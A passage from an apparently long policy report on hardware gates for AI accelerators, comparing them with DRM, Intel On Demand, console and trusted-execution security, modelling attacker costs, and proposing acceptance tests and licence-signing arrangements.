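Ansari suggests a different kind of hybrid, in which the mechanism depends on the setting. Regulators could adapt existing usage counters for cloud companies that cooperate, and reserve enclosed guarantee processors for international agreements, where the owner may be a hostile state. The counters would be available sooner, and a cooperative company has less reason to attack them.

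Petrie proposes starting with firmware and moving to fixed circuits later, using the same licence format for both. An authoriser could then set up its signing servers and approval process while chipmakers were still designing the fixed circuits, and keep using them when the new chips arrived.

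## What rights management and paid-feature locks show

Companies were selling products that restrict their owners long before anyone proposed gates on AI chips. Digital rights management (DRM) limits what buyers can do with films, music and software. Paid-feature locks keep part of a device switched off until the owner pays for it. Like a gate on training, both have to work on a device owned by the person they restrict.

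### How rights management works

A typical DRM system encrypts a film or song and supplies the key separately, in a licence. The security engineer Ross Anderson explains in his textbook chapter *Copyright and DRM* (2020) that this key is itself encrypted with a key unique to the user, and that the licence also states what the user may do with the file. The seller relies on the playback program to follow those rules.

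Encryption usually keeps a message secret from everyone except its recipient, but in digital rights management (DRM) the recipient is also the opponent. A paying customer's device must contain the key so that he can watch the film, and he can examine the device for as long as he likes.

*The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by Biddle, England and colleagues at Microsoft, assumes that some users will defeat any widely sold system. It classes a system as weak against "break once, break everywhere" attacks if breaking one device gives an attacker the knowledge to break all the others, and as strong if that knowledge is useless on other devices.

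They also thought it easier to tie a program to one machine than to protect a film. A lock on a program only has to resist tampering, whereas a lock on a film must also hide a secret. A gate that checks public-key signatures is more like the lock on a program, because the chip contains no key that an attacker could use to forge a licence. Even so, Biddle and colleagues observed that attackers had broken every software copy-protection system used up to then.

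Hobbyists usually defeated these systems by removing the checks from the program. Some sellers responded by moving an essential part of the program into a dongle, a small device that plugs into the computer. Petrie's security blocks apply the same principle by withholding a function the chip needs.

Some early business software had a deadman's switch. In 1981 Anderson worked for a company whose stock-control program displayed a fault number every few months and asked the user to call technical support. The number was the customer's encrypted licence number. If it matched the caller's company, the support staff gave out a password that kept the program running for another few months. Anderson writes that a customer who understood the mechanism could easily have defeated it, but the caller was usually a junior clerk who took the message for an ordinary fault.

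### Video discs

DVDs went on sale in late 1996 with an encryption method called the Content Scramble System (CSS). Player manufacturers received secret keys, and each disc held hundreds of encrypted copies of its own key, one for each player key. If a player key leaked, the film industry could leave the matching copy off new discs.

In October 1999 programmers released DeCSS, which decrypted DVDs using a key from a poorly protected software player. The DVD encryption, called CSS, was so weak that other people soon worked out many more player keys, so blocking the leaked one would have achieved little. Biddle and colleagues treat CSS as a model case of "break once, break everywhere". The code spread through websites, newsgroups and T-shirts, although US law made it a crime to develop such tools.

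After CSS, the encryption system used on DVDs, was broken, the industry couldn't replace it without making new discs unplayable on existing players. It relied on lawsuits instead and designed a stronger system for the next generation of discs. DVDs were still a huge commercial success. A film studio can tolerate a broken lock if most customers keep paying, but compliance by most developers isn't enough for a regulator trying to prevent even one dangerous training run.

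Blu-ray discs use the stronger system, AACS, which can give each player its own set of keys. Every disc carries data from which a player can calculate the disc's key, unless the licensing body has revoked the player's keys. Attackers extracted keys from software players within about a year of the first AACS discs in 2006. The licensing body revoked those keys for new discs in 2007, and owners of the affected players had to install an update. Revocation limited the damage but could not protect discs already sold, and attackers later found more keys.

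Revocation worked as well as it did because owners installed updates so they could watch new films. An accelerator needs nothing new to keep training models, so only expiring licences would give its owner a similar reason to install updates.

### Game consoles and phones

Game consoles are a closer match for a gate than video discs, because they check signatures before they run a program. Sony's PlayStation 3, released in 2006, ran only software that Sony had signed. In December 2010 researchers showed that Sony had made the basic error of reusing a number that should be secret and new for each signature, which exposed a private signing key. Sony released new firmware and changed the keys in later consoles, but it could not easily make consoles already sold reject the exposed key.

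Petrie's main design uses elliptic-curve signatures, the same family Sony used. An authoriser that repeated Sony's mistake would reveal its private key even if the chips were perfect. Even a correctly produced signature doesn't help if the manufacturer signs the wrong thing, as NVIDIA did with the driver that disabled its mining limiter.

Microsoft's Xbox One has one of the best security records of any such device. It went on sale in November 2013, and for years it ran only officially signed games and older titles that Microsoft had made compatible, according to Windows Report's *Xbox One Security Streak Broken After Console Reportedly Hacked* (2026). In early 2026, more than 12 years after the launch, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen demonstrated an attack that breaks the boot ROM, the permanent code that the chip runs first, by disturbing the chip's voltage.

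Microsoft can't fix this flaw with an update, because nobody can rewrite the boot ROM. But the damage was limited because the attack works only on the 2013 model and not on the revised hardware of the later One S and One X. The attack is also difficult and requires several modifications to each console, according to Pure Xbox's *The day has finally arrived* (2026).

The 12 years reflect the attackers' motivation as well as the console's security. From 2016 Microsoft let owners run their own programs in a developer mode, which gave hobbyists less reason to attack. Someone may also have found an earlier attack and kept it secret. A government that broke a gate on AI chips would be much less likely than a console hacker to present the method at a conference.

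Apple introduced Activation Lock in 2013 to make stolen phones less useful, which is similar to the purpose of a gate on smuggled chips. Apple's servers record which account each phone belongs to. After a thief erases a phone, it must contact Apple during setup, and setup can't continue without the owner's password. If the thief blocks the phone's connection, he can't finish setting it up.

In 2019 a researcher published a flaw in the boot ROM of iPhones released between 2011 and 2017. Others used it to make tools that bypassed Activation Lock on those models, although the unlocked phones often could not make calls. Apple fixed the flaw in newer chips but could not repair the old ones.

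### Intel On Demand

Intel On Demand is the closest commercial precedent for licences that control a data-center chip. Intel shipped some server processors with built-in features switched off and sold digital certificates that switched them on. It had tried something similar in the early 2010s with the Intel Upgrade Service, which let owners of one low-end Pentium processor buy a code that unlocked extra cache memory and Hyper-Threading, a feature that lets one core work on two tasks at once. Reviewers and enthusiasts were hostile and Intel soon dropped the service, as TechRadar's *'Widely panned' is an understatement! Intel kills pay-as-you-go hardware upgrades* recounts.

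Intel unveiled the newer scheme in 2021 as Software Defined Silicon. The company later renamed it Intel On Demand and offered it on the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon server processors. The table shows the features on sale, based on Intel's product page and Lenovo's *Using Intel on Demand* (2024), a manual for buyers of Lenovo servers.

| Feature | Purpose |
|---|---|
| QuickAssist Technology | Encrypts and compresses data |
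| Dynamic Load Balancer | Manages queues of work for the processor's cores |
| Data Streaming Accelerator | Moves and transforms data |
| In-Memory Analytics Accelerator | Speeds up databases and data analysis |
| Software Guard Extensions, 512 GB | Isolates programs in encrypted memory |
| Virtual RAID on CPU (fifth generation) | Manages groups of storage drives |

Customers could pay once to activate a feature permanently or pay for usage. Server companies handled the sales. HPE offered only payment by use, Supermicro offered only permanent activation, and Lenovo offered both.

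Permanent activation on a Lenovo server after purchase worked as follows:

1. The customer ordered a feature and received an authorisation code by email.
2. On Lenovo's website, the customer entered the code, the server's type and serial number, and the processor's permanent ID.
3. The website generated an activation key for that processor, which the customer uploaded to the server.
4. The server passed the activation message to the processor.
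5. The processor checked the message using an authentication certificate in its internal memory. If the message was genuine, the processor changed its configuration.
6. The customer switched the server off and on again to make the feature available.

The Intel engineer Box (2022) explains in *Intel Software Defined Silicon* that the processor's hardware performs the check in step 5. The Linux driver he submitted only passes messages to the hardware, so an owner would not get around the check by rewriting the driver.

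The activation keys are much like Petrie's firmware licences. Each key worked on only one processor, customers with several keys had to install them in the order they acquired them, and the manual lists an error message for a processor that runs out of memory for keys.

Replacing a broken processor required a new activation key. The customer entered the IDs of the old and new processors on the website and chose the features to transfer. Lenovo's instructions do not include switching off the features on the old processor. That is reasonable if the processor is broken, but an authoriser of AI chips would need proof that the old chip no longer worked. Otherwise, an owner could report a working chip as broken and obtain a licence for another.

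On Demand also included a meter. The Linux kernel documentation (2022) describes two certificates that software can read from the processor, one covering its current licences and the other its use of paid features. In the format documented by Intel (2022), the usage certificate contains the processor's ID, a counter for each feature and a master counter that records how long the processor has been switched on. Each counter has 32 bits and by default counts in seconds, so it would take about 136 years to reach its limit.

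The processor can also sign digital fingerprints of the memory that holds these certificates, which lets an outside party detect altered records. This is a documented design for a usage meter with attestation on a commercial server processor. The meter measures time rather than arithmetic, and the certificate has no field for a maximum, so the design supports billing but does not gate computation.

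Intel justified the scheme by saying that the features suit different kinds of work, so few customers need all of them at once. Computing's *Intel introduces pay-as-you-go server chip service* reports this reasoning and says that Intel did not publish prices at launch. A customer whose needs changed could activate a feature without replacing the processor.

Many buyers objected to the scheme. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that the main complaint was that customers would pay twice for circuits already inside the processors they had bought. TechInsights' *It's On Demand and Nobody Asked for It* compares the scheme with BMW's heated seats, which were installed in every car but activated in some countries only for drivers who paid. TechRadar reports that large cloud companies showed little interest and that smaller businesses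 worried about long-term costs and complexity.

The reader comments in LWN's *Comments on "Thoughts on software-defined silicon"* (2022) are weaker evidence but cover both sides. Some readers defended Intel's scheme as ordinary pricing, since chipmakers already disable working parts of processors to sell them more cheaply. Others feared that Intel would move to subscriptions and disable features when customers stopped paying. One reader considered it a security threat to let a remote company or government decide what a processor may do. Another, who had worked for a hardware company with a similar system, recalled that its large customers negotiated to have every feature included.

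Intel appears to have abandoned On Demand, though it made no formal announcement. TechSpot reports that Intel archived the project's public documentation repository on 10 November 2025 and removed many related web pages. The newer Xeon 6 processors also lack the scheme, according to HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model*.

On Demand therefore failed commercially rather than technically. No bypass appears to have been published, but that is weak evidence that the lock was secure, because few customers wanted the features and an attacker had little to gain. The commercial failure is more informative. On Demand withheld only extra features, so customers could ignore it and still use the rest of the processor. A gate on training would restrict the chip's main purpose and offer its owner nothing in return, so chipmakers could hardly expect customers to choose it.

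### Neural networks locked to hardware

Some researchers have applied rights management to AI models themselves, to make a stolen copy useless on any hardware the developer has not authorised. In *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models* (2020), Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava trained neural networks with a secret key that authorised chips contain. Anyone can download the model, but it loses most of its accuracy on a chip without the key.

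*Deep-Lock* (2020) presents a method for locking a neural network with a master key without changing the network's structure. With the wrong key, the network classifies its inputs at random. A thief might try to repair a locked model by training it further on his own data, but *Deep-Lock* reports that the lock withstood this attack in tests on several kinds of network.

Other methods use physical properties of the chip in place of a stored key. *Older and Wiser* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that deliberately ages a chip's circuits in a random pattern and then adjusts the model to that pattern. The models kept nearly all their accuracy on authorised chips but were only 10% accurate on others, the same as guessing among ten equally common categories. The method does not require manufacturers to redesign the chip.

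*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford and Saravanan, 2024) has the more modest goal of making unauthorised use of a model inconvenient. A thief could still run the model after adjusting it substantially. One of the paper's locks depends on hardware characteristics such as the number of clock cycles an arithmetic operation takes. Another makes the model incompatible with quantization, which stores parameters with fewer bits so that a model can run on cheaper hardware. Both locks add negligible overhead.

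A gate on training has to restrain the developer, and none of these methods could do that, because the developer chooses whether to lock the model and can keep an unlocked copy. The locks could be useful after an approved run, for example if a regulator wanted a cooperative developer to make the model harder to steal. But the published tests used image-recognition networks and other small models, so they don't show how well the locks would work on a language model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

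### One film and ten thousand chips

A gate on training has an important advantage over DRM. Once someone uses a single broken player to remove the encryption from a film, anyone can copy the result. Unlocking an accelerator frees only that one, and a large training run needs thousands.

If each chip performs *r* useful operations per second, *N* chips complete a run of *C* operations in the time

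*T* = *C*/(*Nr*).

The table uses *r* = 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second, about what an H100 achieves at 40% of its peak speed. It assumes that adding chips does not reduce their efficiency.

| Unlocked chips | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79 years | 792 years | 7,922 years |
| 100 | 289 days | 7.9 years | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 7.9 years |
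| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 289 days |

An attacker who unlocked 100 chips could not complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in any useful time. If the same proportion of video players were broken, the film industry would already have lost control of its films. A gate can therefore tolerate some broken chips, as long as an attacker can't gather enough of them in one place.

The advantage is smaller for smaller models. The same 100 chips would take about 139 days to perform the 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP used to train Covenant-72B.

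The advantage also ends when the training run does. A finished model is a file, and its owner can copy it as easily as a film. If a developer completed one forbidden run and published the model, anyone with suitable hardware could use it without breaking the gate on training, so the gate would have to prevent that first run.

### Shared flaws and determined states

People can also copy methods of attack. Biddle and colleagues point out that the networks used to distribute films also distribute tools for breaking DRM. The advantage in the table would therefore disappear if every accelerator had the same firmware flaw. Rohlf sees chip gates as very similar to DRM in design and enforcement.

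He also expects gates to attract stronger attackers. CNAS cites the iPhone as an example of on-chip security already in use, and Rohlf agrees that the phone's Secure Enclave, a protected part of the chip, has largely withstood attacks in recent years. But he argues that a state trying to evade export controls would spend far more than anyone has spent unlocking iPhones. The Xbox One's 12 years are therefore a poor guide to how long a gate would hold against a state.

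Requiring physical work on every chip, as the Xbox One attack does, might not be enough either. Suppose that unlocking a chip took a technician eight hours. Unlocking 10,000 chips would take 80,000 hours, or about a year's work for 40 people. At $100 an hour, the labour would cost $8 million, which a state could afford even though a hobbyist could not. The chips themselves would cost $300 million, at an assumed price of $30,000 each.

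The risk of destroying chips would matter more. If half the attempts ruined the chip, the attacker would have to buy 20,000 chips to get 10,000 working ones, which would add $300 million to the cost. A console owner may be unwilling to risk his only console, but a state can treat destroyed chips as an expense. A tamper response would therefore have to destroy a large share of the chips under attack to make much difference to a state.

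Biddle and colleagues found it hard to judge how well DRM worked, partly because people could usually get the same content elsewhere without protection. Rohlf argues that a gate on accelerators likewise protects nothing if an attacker can get enough equally powerful chips without one. Even a perfect gate would not affect chips sold before it was introduced.

### When the law supports the lock

Software companies had more success with business customers than with hobbyists, even though their locks were imperfect. Suing an individual over a copied program cost more than it recovered, but a large company was worth suing. From 1988, Microsoft and its trade groups brought prominent cases against large firms that tolerated unlicensed copies. Firms could still defeat licence servers, which control how many people in a company can use a program, but Anderson writes that large firms found this unattractive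 after a few had been sued.

A domestic AI company with 10,000 accelerators is more like those business customers than a film pirate. It has a known address, valuable property and employees who could report it. Even an imperfect gate might therefore be enough to deter it, because violations would have to be deliberate and would be easier to prove in court. A hostile state would face no such threat from another country's courts, so a gate on its chips would have to be much harder to bypass.

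Courts can also restrain whoever controls the lock. In 1993 an English court convicted the director of a software company whose customers had to regularly enter unlock codes or lose access to their data. He had withheld a code to force a customer to pay a disputed invoice, and the court treated this as an unauthorised modification of the customer's computer under the Computer Misuse Act. An authoriser that could stop a company's accelerators would likewise need clear legal limits on when it could refuse a licence.

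## Testing whether a gate holds

Before accepting or rejecting a gate, an evaluator must decide who might attack it. O'Gara and colleagues call a device tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the skill and money to tamper with it, and tamper-resistant if tampering costs more than some of those attackers can afford. A gate could therefore be tamper-proof if the relevant attackers are all companies, but only tamper-resistant if they also include states.

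### Three opponents

CNAS distinguishes attackers by how much they will spend and how much they fear discovery. For a gate on training, the main cases are a firm that fears being caught, a well-funded secret project and a state that acts openly.

A firm that fears being caught can involve only a few trusted employees, because anyone else might report it. Petrie and Aarne expect such a firm to look for firmware flaws that it could pass off as accidents, or to alter a few devices and report them lost. But fear of exposure does not always keep such schemes small. Dozens of Volkswagen employees helped alter the company's cars to cheat on emissions tests.

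Tamper evidence is usually enough against this opponent, provided that inspectors visit and the penalties outweigh the gains. But it only deters tampering. A firm with 10,000 unlocked H100s could perform 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 29 days, so inspectors who came every three months might not find the broken seals until the run had ended. If even one forbidden run would be unacceptable, the gate has to disable the chip as soon as it detects tampering.

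The main opponent in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* is a secret project with $1 billion and considerable hardware expertise. The design aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. Tamper evidence could expose such a project at a site that inspectors visit, but nobody would check the seals on smuggled chips in a hidden data center, so those chips have to be disabled immediately. A state that secretly breaks a treaty poses a similar problem, but it has more staff and may have helped design the gate.

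A state that acts openly has no reason to care about broken seals. Petrie and Aarne suggest that it might assign thousands of experts to find a flaw and then exploit it on all its accelerators. To hold against such a state, the gate must disable each chip before the attackers can remove the controls.

Ansari proposes tamper evidence as the standard even for states, comparing it to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. That standard suits a treaty whose members still want to appear compliant, but it would not restrain a state that had left the treaty and kept its chips.

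### The cost of each unlocked chip

The most useful measure of a gate's strength is what an attacker pays for each working chip. If an attack has a one-off cost of *F* and a recurring cost of *c* for each chip, the average cost per chip of unlocking *N* chips is

*F*/*N* + *c*.

If the secret project spends its whole $1 billion on unlocking 10,000 chips, it pays an average of $100,000 per chip. That average does not show how well the gate would hold against a larger or smaller attacker. The table compares two hypothetical gates that each cost $1 billion to defeat on 10,000 chips.

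| Chips unlocked | Cost per chip if *F* = $900 million and *c* = $10,000 | Cost per chip if *F* = $10 million and *c* = $99,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $910,000 | $109,000 |
| 10,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 100,000 | $19,000 | $99,100 |
| 1,000,000 | $10,900 | $99,010 |

A high one-off cost keeps out small attackers, but a state with a million chips can spread that cost across all of them. A high recurring cost protects against both. Other attackers can also avoid the one-off cost if someone publishes or sells the method.

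Attempts that destroy chips add to the recurring cost. If a fraction *s* of attempts succeeds, every failure ruins a chip and each ruined chip is worth *v*, the recurring cost per working chip becomes

(*c* + (1 − *s*)*v*)/*s*.

With chips worth $30,000, a 90% success rate adds about $3,300 per working chip in ruined hardware. A 10% success rate adds $270,000.

The evaluator should compare the cost of unlocking a chip with the cost of the attacker's cheapest alternative. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* uses a 2023 price of $30,000 for an H100. If unlocking one chip costs $100,000, the same money would buy three ungated chips at that price, so unlocking makes sense only if smugglers charge more than about 3.3 times the normal price. Smuggled chips have no public list price, and the 2023 figure is old, so an evaluator would need current quotes.

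Renting ungated chips could cost even less. At an assumed rate of $3 an hour, $100,000 would rent an H100 for 3.8 years. Renting 10,000 of them for the 29 days that a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP takes would cost about $21 million, or $2,100 per chip. While ungated chips can be rented at that price, making the gate more expensive than that to defeat would do little to prevent a single run of this size. Stronger gates become more valuable as ungated chips become scarce.

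There is little evidence on what attacks cost. *The Role of Cost in the Integration of Security Features* (2021), which concerns smart-card chips, estimates that developing an attack on an unprotected chip costs thousands of euros, or a couple of million at most. A €2 million attack used on 10,000 chips would cost €200 per chip. For a chip with built-in security, the paper suggests that an attack could, in the worst case, cost about as much as developing the chip. It puts the cost of adding security features at tens or hundreds of millions of euros. These are broad estimates for much smaller chips than AI accelerators, and they don't give a recurring cost per chip.

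Researchers disagree about whether that recurring cost would deter a state. Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a highly capable state to edit or probe thousands of chips individually, and worries more about a backdoor added to a whole production run. Petrie and Aarne think a state could make physical attacks systematic, depending on the success rate, the equipment available and the time each chip takes. They say the marginal cost of defeating the best enclosures is hard to estimate. Settling the question would require attack trials on accelerators.

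### Certified security devices

The closest existing certification is FIPS 140, a US government standard for devices that store and use cryptographic keys. Laboratories test each device against one of four levels.

| Level | Main physical protection | Value for a gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts | Little against an owner with tools |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering | Could support inspections |
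| 3 | A strong enclosure that erases keys when someone opens a cover | Could stop simple attempts to open the device |
| 4 | Sensors that detect intrusion from any direction and erase the keys, with protection against abnormal voltage and temperature | Closest to the protection a gate needs |

In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with level 4 certification, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken them, but the companies disclose little about the devices' defences, and Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures. In 2001 researchers extracted a key from an older IBM device, the 4758, through a software flaw, without having to get past its enclosure.

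A level 4 certificate for a guarantee processor would be useful evidence, but it would not show that the whole gate works. The standard concerns protecting keys, and an accelerator might keep computing after its keys are gone. O'Gara and colleagues also point out that much hardware security research deals with low-power devices such as smart cards, while AI chips use hundreds of watts. They suggest a similar standard for AI hardware, with extra requirements for side channels and high-performance chips.

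### The record of trusted execution environments

Researchers keep finding weaknesses in trusted execution environments, which have had much more public testing than enclosures for AI chips. The table lists examples since 2023. Those up to February 2025 come from a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk. SGX and TDX are Intel's systems, and SEV-SNP is AMD's.

| Date | Weakness | Systems affected |
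|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Downfall | SGX |
| 2023 | CacheWarp | SEV-SNP |
| 2024 | TDXdown and Heckler | TDX |
| February 2025 | Faulty signature check on processor updates | SEV-SNP |
| October 2025 | TEE.fail | TDX, SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's confidential computing |
| April 2026 | Fabricked | SEV-SNP |
| August 2026 | Mior and Skyfall | SEV-SNP |
| September 2026 | DDRop | TDX and SEV-SNP |

TEE.fail is a physical attack that uses about $1,000 of equipment. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), it takes three minutes and requires control of the operating system. Needing both physical access and operating system control gives cloud customers some protection against outsiders, but it doesn't stop the machine's owner, who has both. At three minutes each, one person could attack 1,250 eight-GPU servers in about 63 hours, plus the time needed to open and restart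 them.

The manufacturers do not promise that their products will withstand such attacks. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD states that it plans no fix because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also treats physical attacks as out of scope. AMD excludes some attacks that need no physical access as well. Its *TDXRay* places the reported side channels outside the company's threat model.

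The Fabricked attack used only software. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reports that the attack succeeded every time in the researchers' tests and could forge attestation reports. AMD released its first fixes for Mior and Skyfall in August 2026 and planned further firmware for server makers in November and December, according to The Hacker News (2026). An owner trying to defeat a gate would not install such fixes unless the licence required them.

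An owner who uses these weaknesses to forge attestation can lie about what the chips have done, which would defeat a gate that issues licences based on that evidence. The owner still could not forge a licence signed with a key that the authoriser keeps elsewhere, so the weaknesses would not automatically unlock a gated accelerator. The evaluator should therefore trace which of the gate's decisions depend on attestation, and reject any that rely on a system whose manufacturer excludes attacks by the owner from its threat model.

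### What the 2024 demonstration proved

In July 2024 the start-up Mithril Security and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, demonstrated AICert, a tool for recording how a developer had trained a model. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes how the tool uses a trusted platform module (TPM), a security component available in most servers. The TPM records digital fingerprints of the software the machine starts with. It then links the training code and data to the finished model's parameters in a signed certificate.

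The demonstration showed that existing server hardware could produce such a certificate for work done on GPUs. An auditor with access to the data could check that the data's fingerprint matched the one in the certificate. The code is public, so others can repeat the demonstration.

AICert covered only fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, and required publicly available data and a Microsoft Azure account. It did not detect poisoned data or models. Aguirre and Millet call the certificates unforgeable, but acknowledge that no third party had audited the tool and that nobody had yet tested its robustness. The same partners' earlier project, described in Future of Life Institute's *Hardware-Backed Compute Governance* (2023), also used measures whose security still needed testing and improvement.

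Like other record-keeping software, AICert was not a gate, because a developer could train without it. The demonstration can count as evidence that record-keeping works when the user cooperates, but not that a gate would hold if its owner tried to bypass it.

### Ansari's feasibility ratings

Ansari's April 2026 review rates 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware. It uses four ratings adapted from technology readiness levels, a common scale from 1 for a basic idea to 9 for a proven system. Some mechanisms have more than one rating because their simpler versions are closer to use.

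| Rating | Readiness levels | Monitoring and administrative measures | Gates and related hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | Cloud records, workload classification with cooperative users, power monitoring, trade-data analysis, inspections, cloud access control, export controls, reporting rules | None |
| Near-term | 4–6 | Workload classification that resists disguise, customer identity checks, location tracking by software, chip registries, broader controls on chip production | Attestation using commercial hardware, external limits on cluster networks |
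| Requires research and development | 2–3 | Cryptographic proof of training | On-chip metering, embedded off-switches, remote disablement, hardware-enforced licences, flexHEG, attestation that withstands states |
| Speculative | 1 | None | Approval of training by several parties, networking limits built into chips |

Ansari also rates remote disablement as politically speculative, because many countries would object to another state controlling their chips.

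The ratings come from a review of publications from 2022 to 2026, not from new tests. Ansari grouped similar proposals, rated the most advanced publicly documented version of each, and chose the lower rating where sources disagreed. Secret government work could therefore be further ahead. The ratings also include errors from the literature. For the workload classification rating, Ansari cites the misread 95% figure from the MIT Supercloud data.

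A mechanism can also work reliably and still be easy for its owner to defeat. Readiness ratings can help an evaluator decide which designs are mature enough to test, but they can't replace security tests.

### An acceptance procedure

No complete gate is publicly available to test, so the procedure below combines methods that researchers have proposed separately. The evaluator first specifies the opponent, how many chips it needs and the price of its cheapest alternative, then uses these to set a target for how much it should cost the opponent to unlock each chip.

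The gate should then pass five tests. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, which examines threats to chips from design through production, finds that no single technique gives enough protection. It recommends that neutral organisations carry out stricter checks on the most critical chips.

**Design audit.** Auditors check the circuit plans, firmware and key-handling procedures for ways for computations to avoid the gate, test modes that disable it and secrets that would unlock many chips. Mathematical proofs can cover the most critical code, although O'Gara and colleagues doubt that anyone could prove every component secure under all conditions. For embedded security blocks, auditors should also check the size of the final circuit. Ansari thinks the proposed 40,000 transistors per block leave little room for defences against side channels and voltage disturbances.

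An audit can miss changes made in the factory. It can also miss a deliberate weakness that looks like an ordinary engineering choice, which is a particular risk if a state helped design a gate it will be subject to.

**Imaging of sampled chips.** A laboratory takes apart randomly chosen chips and compares them with the approved design. If a fraction *q* of the chips has been altered, a sample of *n* chips includes at least one of them with probability

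1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>n</sup>.

The table gives the sample needed for a 95% chance, with each destroyed chip worth $30,000.

| Altered chips in a million | Sample needed | Value of chips destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 | $0.9 million |
| 10,000 | 299 | $9 million |
| 1,000 | 2,995 | $90 million |

If the factory had made the 10,000 altered chips that a secret project wants, a sample of about 300 chips would therefore probably include one. This assumes that the laboratory recognises every alteration it sees. O'Gara and colleagues warn that hidden changes become harder to find as chips grow more complex. Imaging would also miss altered chips that someone removed from the production line before the laboratory drew its sample.

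In an independent attack trial, a team with no stake in the gate tries to defeat it. The team gets the full design documents, since a state might steal them. CNAS recommends such trials and rewards for outsiders who report flaws. It suggests starting with a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of existing AI chips. If a chipmaker won't cooperate, O'Gara and colleagues suggest testing some defences on FPGAs first.

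The team should keep attacking after its first success. The time and money spent on the first chip show roughly what it takes to develop the attack, and repeating it on dozens more shows the cost per chip and the success rate. If 30 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be almost 10%. That may be acceptable if every failure destroys the chip, because the attacker would ruin about nine chips for each one he unlocked. If failures leave the chip intact, he can try again on the same one.

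Trials can't rule out an attack that the testing team didn't think of or couldn't afford. Petrie and Aarne's proposed programme for developing flexHEG would cost $10–100 million in total, at most a tenth of the secret project's budget.

**False-halt rates.** The evaluator runs gated chips on ordinary work and counts how often the gate halts them by mistake. One false halt per 1,000 chips each year would be rare compared with ordinary hardware faults. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than this, the evaluator would need about 3,000 chip-years without a false halt, for example by running 12,000 chips for three months.

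A three-month test would miss faults that appear as parts age, and could miss rare events that halt many chips at once. The evaluator should therefore deliberately cause power cuts, cooling failures and licence-server outages, and measure how long the whole cluster takes to recover.

**Field inspection.** Inspectors compare the chips at a site with a register, examine their enclosures and check that the equipment around them is wired as declared. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* treats guards, access controls and inspection as prerequisites, and does not rely solely on seals or signing keys. Petrie and Aarne note that researchers have reportedly defeated some Cold War seals, but think it would be hard to defeat the seals on a large share of a data center's accelerators without detection.

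Inspectors are less likely to detect tampering when only a few chips have been altered. If an owner has altered 10 of 100,000 chips to bridge separate clusters, inspectors who examine 300 at random have only a 3% chance of finding one. They should therefore concentrate on devices that connect clusters and investigate every chip reported lost. Inspectors will also miss hidden sites and anything that an owner can reverse between visits. If a state refuses them entry, the decision has to rest on the other four tests.

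Acceptance of a gate should also expire. O'Gara and colleagues report that the microscopes and ion beams used to examine and alter chips are getting cheaper, which lowers the recurring cost of an attack while the chip stays the same. They estimate that an accelerator's working life is around three years, so an evaluator might have to repeat the attack trials at least once during that time.

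## Putting gates into service

Even after a gate passes its tests, someone must sign its licences. The signer can stop other people's computers, so buyers and governments will care at least as much about who signs as about the circuits.

### Who signs the licences

A manufacturer could start soonest. NVIDIA already signs the firmware for its GPUs and has servers that could deliver licences. But a manufacturer might withhold licences for profit, for example to push owners of old chips into buying new ones or to hold back a cloud company that designs competing chips. The English software director withheld an unlock code for a similar reason, over a single disputed invoice.

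A manufacturer might also sign licences too readily, because it could lose a customer by refusing. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that NVIDIA led a lobbying effort in 2025 against the Gain AI Act, which would have let American companies buy AI chips ahead of Chinese companies. A company with that interest in sales would have a conflict of interest when deciding which customers may keep computing.

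A government has less to gain from sales but could use licences for political ends. It could stop a foreign company's chips during a trade dispute, or license its own military and favoured firms while refusing their rivals. American officials have objected to foreign governments having this kind of power. Castro points to the Biden administration's concern that China could remotely disable connected cars on American roads and cranes in American ports.

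Government policy can also change quickly. The Trump administration has allowed some Chinese customers to buy H200 GPUs, deciding case by case. The AI Overwatch Act, a bill now before Congress, would block sales of the next generation to China for at least 18 months. If one government signed every licence, a foreign data center's future could depend on that government's next election.

Under a *k*-of-*n* rule, one signer can sometimes still stop a chip. Suppose an Indian company owns American accelerators, and the possible signers are the United States, India and an international body.

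| Rule | Can the United States stop the chips alone? | Can the other two license them against its wishes? |
|---|---|---|
| All three must sign | Yes | No |
| The United States and one other must sign | Yes | No |
| Any two must sign | No | Yes |

The answers in each row are always opposite, because if the United States can't stop the chips alone, the other two signatures must be enough without it. So no signing rule can both guarantee American export controls and protect buyers from an American shutdown. A government that wanted licences to enforce its export controls would insist on a veto, and extra signers would then do little to reassure its foreign customers.

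In a treaty between rivals, each side wants a say over the other's chips. If both had a veto, either could halt the other's training but would have to expect retaliation. If any two of three signatures were enough to authorize training, the third signer would decide every dispute between the rivals, so both would try to control that signer.

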